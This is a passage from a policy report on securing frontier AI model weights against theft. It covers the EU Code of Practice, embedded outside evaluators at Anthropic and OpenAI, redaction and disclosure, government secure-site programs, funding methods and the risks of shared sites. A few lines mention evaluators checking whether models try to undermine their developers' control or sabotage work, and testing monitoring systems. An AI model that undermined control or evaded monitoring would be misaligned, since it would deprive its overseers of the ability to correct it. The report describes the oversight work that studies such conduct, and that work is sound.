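The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to requiring a readiness plan. Signatories must name the attackers they mean to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, and adopt measures that fit. They must also describe the protection they would need at each higher level of risk and estimate when their models will reach that level. These are two parts of a readiness plan. The Code doesn't require signatories to say how long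 the protection would take to put in place, or to prove that they have started the slow parts.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, covers the company's duties under both the California law and the Code. It lists encryption, approval by several people, logging, staff screening, limits on outgoing connections and outside attack tests, but gives no RAND level, named attacker or timetable for anything stronger. For the EU, the document is only the public summary of a longer framework, so the EU's AI Office may know more than the public does. The office could, without any change in the law, ask OpenAI for an activation time for each level of risk.

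Companies' voluntary policies don't fill the gap. Stelling and colleagues scored the 2025 frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Developers often promised to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance, which limits what anyone can check before the danger arises. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 54 percent, so developers could have written much better frameworks even then. The scores measure only what the companies wrote down, and some companies may do more than they promise.

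### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, outsiders have been able to see more than these documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." He said their job includes reporting incidents and verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

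Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions.

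OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and covers four organizations, each with its own task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for the other two.

| Evaluator | Company | Size or length | Task |
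|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Assess risks and publish the results |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then test its monitoring |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests |
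| Goodfire | OpenAI | No published end date | Study the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI gives evaluators access to what each task needs, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints. Its chief executive had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that OpenAI did this voluntarily.

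None of the four tasks at OpenAI is about theft. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. METR's role at Anthropic could extend to theft, because Anthropic's public commitments include dated security goals and Amodei wants evaluators to verify commitments. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic covered other risks, such as sabotage by a model. METR's staff are experts in testing models, so a check on shielding or vetting would need different people.

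Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its findings can still be useful, since a team that sees internal records can discover that a deadline has slipped. A company that can end access may do so just as the findings become embarrassing, so outside teams checking readiness should have access for a fixed term that the company can't cut short.

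Evaluators also add to the security problem, because anyone who can copy a checkpoint should be vetted. A company could let someone check its readiness without giving them any access to its models, because the contracts, building tests, vetting files and drill records they would need contain no weights.

### Publishing evidence without helping attackers

The evidence that would convince the public could also help a thief. A list of gaps shows where to attack, and the date for closing each gap shows how long the thief has. If a company announced that it would finish vetting its staff in September 2027, a foreign intelligence service would know to place its agent before then. Anthropic gives this risk and the commercial value of some of the information as reasons for using evaluators, who can see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

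The two audiences need different things, which makes the conflict smaller than it looks. The public can judge a company fairly well from:

- the target level and the attackers it covers
- the activation time the company claims, and the one the checker found
- the date of the last check and who did it
- how many gaps remain, and how many are past their deadlines

The checker, and perhaps a government agency, would hold the descriptions of the gaps, along with locations, suppliers and names. Even the public list gives a spy some useful information, since a long activation time suggests an easy target. But customers and legislators need the list to learn this, while a leading state can probably find it out anyway.

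Developers can use redactions to hide bad news as well as secrets. METR's work offers several partial remedies. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it also assessed the redactions and found that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified them on balance. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a report from February 2026, METR drew on five passages that the public couldn't see and tried to mark every conclusion that relied on private evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that it left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

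A checker should also compare what a company tells the public with what it writes privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The same could easily happen with readiness. A company whose internal estimate is 5 to 14 months could announce "as little as five months" without saying anything false.

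OpenAI's rules bar Apollo Research from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would be a problem for a readiness checker, who would often learn through conversations that a drill was staged or that the secure site has lost half its staff. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how such limits affect its conclusions. A readiness checker should insist on both rights.

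OpenAI wants evaluators to allow time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a security flaw, but without a deadline, a company could keep the finding secret by never fixing the flaw. The evaluator could publish the details once the company has fixed it. If the deadline passes first, the evaluator could announce that the fix for a serious problem is overdue, without saying what the problem is.

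A company can also commit to a readiness plan without revealing it, by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the full plan. The plan needs to include some random text so that outsiders can't work out its contents by testing guesses against the fingerprint. The company can later show the plan to a regulator, who can use the fingerprint to confirm that the company hasn't changed it, for instance by moving a deadline or dropping an attacker from the list. A match doesn't show that the plan was good, so a checker still has to read it at the start.

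## What governments could fund or supply

An outside check may show that a developer is unready for reasons it can't fix with its own money. A company can buy a shielded building, but it can't read a foreign intelligence service's plans or search classified files on a job candidate. Its hired testers can't fully imitate a state attacker, which can use secret software flaws and recruited insiders. US agencies also have anti-tamper techniques that they haven't shared with commercial chipmakers. Few companies would pay for a complete SL5 data center that they may never need.

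Governments have some of these things, though perhaps not enough. On December 8, 2026, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies and that it was working with the companies to counter them (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Five months earlier, former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

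### A national sprint toward SL5

The most detailed plan for government help is Sella Nevo's 2025 proposal, which IFP published. Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, wants the National Security Council and the White House science office to coordinate work in five areas, and he names agencies for most of that work.

| Area | What the government would do | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|
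| Hardware | Share anti-tamper technology, fund safer AI chips, and map where parts come from | DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department |
| Software | Audit the code AI companies depend on, and develop tools to rewrite it and prove it correct | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| People | Design faster and deeper screening, and help companies control access | CISA, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
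| Facilities | Study, test and then build SL5 data centers | Defense and Energy Departments |
| Operations | Attack important AI systems as a test, and share intelligence about real attackers | NSA, US Cyber Command, CIA |

Rewriting software to make it more secure needs public money less than it did in 2025. Nevo wanted DARPA to expand a program for this work, but companies have since used AI to port very large programs in weeks. Proving that the new code is secure is still hard, so the case for funding that part of the proposal remains stronger.

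In hardware, Nevo wants research to reach at least Technology Readiness Level 5, meaning a component works in a realistic test setting. A chipmaker would still have to turn the component into a product, so research that starts in 2027 could easily miss the SL5 Standard's target of 2028 or 2029. It would be quicker for the government to license techniques it already has. Nevo also suggests a reserve of critical AI components, modeled on the national oil reserve, which would help a company that needs inspected parts quickly.

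Every three months, government teams would carry out test attacks in which they use secret software flaws, break into buildings, trick staff and try out ordinary employees' passwords. No commercial tester offers all of this. Companies would have to fix critical findings quickly. But an agency that uses a secret flaw against a company risks revealing it, so it may save its best ones for real operations. A company that passes may therefore not have faced the strongest attack a state could mount.

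Nevo proposes three steps for facilities. The government would first study whether it could convert existing sites. It would then fund small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train large ones from scratch. These would be used to test equipment, train staff and do sensitive government work. They would also serve as "emergency" sites for models found after training to need much stronger protection. The last step would be full-scale SL5 data centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it runs the Energy Department's national laboratories.

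The pilot sites would improve readiness the most, because a developer without its own secure site could move a dangerous model there. To do that within weeks, the developer would need an agreement, staff with access, and software it had already tested on the site's equipment. The site would also need room for several models, because leading developers often build models with similar abilities at about the same time and may all ask for space in the same few months.

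### A smaller first step

That happened in 2026. Anthropic judged the hacking abilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for a public release, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly showed similar abilities soon afterward. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, responded with ten groups of proposals for the US government. The first concerns theft and sabotage, and it has three parts:

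- The White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office within NIST that tests AI models, would speed up technical standards for high-security data centers. This includes research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware.
- The same agencies would run a small secure inference pilot with industry, to find out whether advanced security measures work and what they cost.
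- The NSA's AI Security Center would offer AI developers and their data centers the kind of voluntary help with detecting threats that it already gives other companies.

Rosen and Covino don't estimate the pilot's cost, which is one of the things the pilot is meant to find out. Nobody has published the cost of a shielded data hall, so the pilot is a better place to start than a full-scale site. If it took in real models and recorded how long each move took, it would also produce the first public evidence about activation time at SL5.

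Two other proposals would help with parts of readiness that money alone can't speed up. Intelligence agencies would track how close foreign developers are to building AI with dangerous abilities and link the warning signs to agreed responses, which could give American developers an earlier signal to raise their security. A reserve of experts who already have clearances could start work in an emergency without the usual wait of about eight months for a Top Secret clearance.

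The memo also asks Congress to give CAISI a legal basis and at least $84 million a year. That budget could cover writing standards and testing models, but a $20 billion data center would need another source of funding.

### What has become law, and what has money

By December 2026, the US government had ordered agencies to do much of this, but it had put little visible money behind it.

| Measure | Latest step | What it offers or requires |
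|---|---|---|
| 2026 defense act, section 1513 | Law since December 18, 2025 | Security rules for companies that supply AI to the Pentagon |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2, 2026 | Voluntary government testing before release; a clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Issued June 5, 2026 | A plan for high-security computing sites; security help for willing companies |
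| Bill to put CAISI into law | Passed a House committee in June 2026 | A legal basis and permission to fund it |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Introduced in the House in June 2025 and the Senate in November 2025 | An NSA guide to protecting AI from foreign attackers |
| 2027 defense bill | Negotiated text released December 8, 2026 | A pilot of tools that check how well AI systems' data is protected |

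The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closest to the sprint. It gave agencies 90 days, until September 3, to plan for the computing they need, including high-security AI facilities, and 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with companies that want help. The help can include threat intelligence, joint test attacks, vetting, protection for data centers, and security research that companies "cannot undertake alone." This covers nearly everything developers lack, but the memorandum does not specify a sum, and the facilities depend on funding from Congress.

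The executive order has the same weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse it is supposed to lead. The NSA's announcement in December suggests that the partnerships have begun, but it doesn't specify how many of a developer's staff could be vetted or how soon a government team could test the developer's site.

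Congress has mostly acted through purchasing rules. Section 1513 of the FY2026 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it buys. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must then build the framework into its contract rules, which will bind companies that develop, store or host AI for it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) adds that the Pentagon must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits. Section 1512 covers dangers such as poisoned data and unauthorized access in AI that the Pentagon uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

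The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would mainly direct the NSA to write a security "playbook" with the help of AI experts. The playbook would help a company decide what to build, but wouldn't help pay for it. Neither version of the bill had become law on its own by early 2026. Provisions like this often pass as part of the annual defense act, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes that year's intelligence bill.

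The CAISI bill would authorize funding for the office, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

### Five ways to pay

A government that does want to spend money on readiness can choose among several methods.

| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Chip protections, shielding and data screening that every developer could use | Nobody has to install the results |
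| Shared facilities | Emergency sites and full-scale secure data centers | Several developers may need the space at once |
| Purchase contracts that demand readiness | Developers that want government customers | Other developers can ignore them |
| Tax relief | Buildings and equipment | It rewards spending, even if activation gets no faster |
| Standby payments | Keeping staff, equipment and space ready | A company may collect the fee for capacity that doesn't work |

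Grants make the most sense where competitors would share the benefit, since no single developer wants to pay for research that helps its rivals. The SL5 Task Force plans to propose joint research with agencies such as DARPA. The other four methods must change what a particular company does, and a version of the earlier cost example shows how much that might cost.

As before, C is the yearly cost of readiness, p the yearly chance of needing the higher level and m the months saved. If K is the company's own loss for each month of delay, the smallest yearly payment that would make readiness worthwhile for the company is

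C − p × m × K.

In the earlier example, readiness costs $500 million a year and saves 27 months. A month of delay costs the world $1 billion, of which the company bears $100 million. If p is 5 percent, the company expects to save 0.05 × 27 × $100 million = $135 million a year, so it needs another $365 million. The expected saving to the world is $1.35 billion a year, which exceeds the $500 million cost, so the payment would be a good use of public money.

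A tax credit would have to cover 73 percent of the company's spending to provide $365 million. A 25 percent credit would provide $125 million, which wouldn't change the company's decision. Companies that had planned to build anyway would also collect it.

A purchase contract would have to bring in $365 million of extra profit a year to make an SL5 data center worth building. At a profit margin of 20 percent, that takes about $1.8 billion in yearly sales. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Contracts of that size can pay for better vetting or regular drills, but a developer would give one up rather than build an SL5 data center to keep it.

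A standby payment of $365 million a year comes to about $30 million a month. Its advantage is that the government can tie it to activation time and stop paying if the company falls behind.

### How standby payments worked for vaccines

The US government has tried this with vaccines. In 2012, the health department chose three centers to keep factories ready for a pandemic. One was a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions, which received a contract worth about $163 million to prepare it. The program's goal for activation time was to produce 50 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine within four months.

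When COVID-19 arrived, the government agreed to pay Emergent up to $628 million more, mostly to reserve space in its plants. The Baltimore plant was soon making both Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's vaccines. In March 2021, news broke that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated Johnson & Johnson's and ruined about 15 million doses. Production stopped for about three months, and the government ended the contract that November. Congressional investigators later found that quality failures had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses.

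The reserved plant started work within months, but inspectors and federal officials had warned in 2020 about poor quality control and too few trained staff. The government had reserved a building and equipment without making sure that people could use them well at full scale.

Emergent's poor performance at one plant isn't enough to show that standby payments fail. The company had prepared for flu and then had to make two new vaccines quickly. An AI site could also find that it had prepared for something different, because the model that needs protection in 2029 may be very unlike the one its staff practiced with.

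A standby contract for AI should therefore pay for results. The government could hold back half of the $30 million each month until an outside team had picked a workload and timed its move. It could stop paying the fee entirely if the site lost too many trained custodians. The contamination also shows why shared emergency sites should give each company separate equipment and keys.

### Public money for rich companies

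Many taxpayers will reasonably ask why they should pay to protect companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. The payment formula partly supports this objection. If the chance of needing the higher level were 20 percent a year, the company in the example would expect to save $540 million, more than readiness costs, so it would not need a government payment to prepare. A company also has a reason to understate this chance to the government, because a lower figure justifies a larger payment.

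*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. That is a good argument for government involvement, but it doesn't mean taxpayers should pay for all of it. The government could require companies to meet a standard at their own expense, while supplying only what they can't buy, such as intelligence and deep vetting.

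Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict security rules could shut out small firms. A new company may also have a dangerous model before it has the money for a secure building. Shared sites and published research would help such a company more than tax relief, since it may have no taxable profit. If the government owns the site, the public also keeps a valuable asset after a developer leaves.

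### Control and secrecy

A developer that depends on the government for its site, vetting and intelligence may find it hard to refuse other requests. The June memorandum describes its security partnerships as voluntary, but it sets much stricter terms for companies that supply AI to the armed forces. Contracts or other means must ensure that no company can disable the AI systems supplied, or materially change them without federal knowledge and approval. To the extent the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

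These terms could hinder an emergency upgrade. A developer that suspects a theft may want to freeze access within hours, which could cut off a military user. It should agree with its government customers in advance on which systems it may shut down without asking.

The agencies that protect AI companies also want things from them. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Press reports had also suggested that the NSA asked companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, and in December the agency did not say whether it had (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). Such a request might be justified, since AI has already broken one proposed encryption standard. But a company would find it harder to judge the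 request on its merits if the same agency were vetting its staff and protecting its model weights.

The civil liberties group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. This concern would apply directly to an emergency site, because the government would have physical control of a model that its developer thought too dangerous to leave elsewhere. The agreement for the site should therefore settle who may run the model and for what purposes, and how the developer can remove or destroy it. A developer will have little bargaining power if it leaves these questions until the week it needs the site.

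Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing intelligence about an attacker would warn the attacker, and the memorandum calls for a classified annex. But secrecy can also hide waste and favoritism. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures. The government could publish how much it pays, which companies receive the money and what activation time each has promised, and show the rest to congressional committees and auditors with clearances.

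### Putting many models in one place

A shared site can have better guards and equipment than most companies can afford, but it also gives a thief more to steal. If five companies each kept one model at their own site, and each site had a 10 percent chance of a successful theft in a year, thieves would steal an average of 0.5 models a year. If all five models were at a shared site with a 4 percent annual chance of a theft that took everything, the average would be 0.2.

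However, a shared site would make the worst case, losing all five models in a year, much more likely. The chance would be 4 percent, compared with 0.001 percent if the five separate sites failed independently. The 4 percent might be too low, because a state would try harder to break into a site that held all five. Separate halls, networks and keys for each company would reduce the danger, and two or three shared sites would be better than one.

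Sensitive information can also accumulate in federal systems. The Congressional Research Service warns that details of AI models and cyber threats stored there could attract attackers. It also expects companies that join the voluntary tests to face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. An agency that offers security help should collect as little of this information as it can. To check a building's shielding, for example, it needs the building's plan but not a copy of the model weights.

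### Countries without an NSA

Most countries have no agency that could supply all of this. The United Kingdom is better placed than most. It has strong intelligence agencies and an AI Security Institute, which grew out of a 2023 task force with £100 million in initial funding. The institute mainly studies and tests AI models, so it is more like CAISI than an agency that builds secure sites. Rosen and Covino want the institute and CAISI to share more information and test models together.

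A developer in a smaller country can still use the public standards and hire private testers, but it would need an ally's help to get intelligence and state-grade testing. The June memorandum directs US officials to share their analysis of foreign AI threats with allies, as appropriate, but the memorandum's partnerships are meant to secure "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies."

Such a developer could also rent space in an ally's secure site, which would be much cheaper than building one, but its own government would then depend on the ally for access to the model. The 2026 export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models showed that this is a serious risk. Several smaller countries could instead share the cost of a site and agree by treaty that no member may block another's access. Negotiating the treaty and building the site would probably take years, so the countries would have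 to start well before any of their developers had a model that needed the site.
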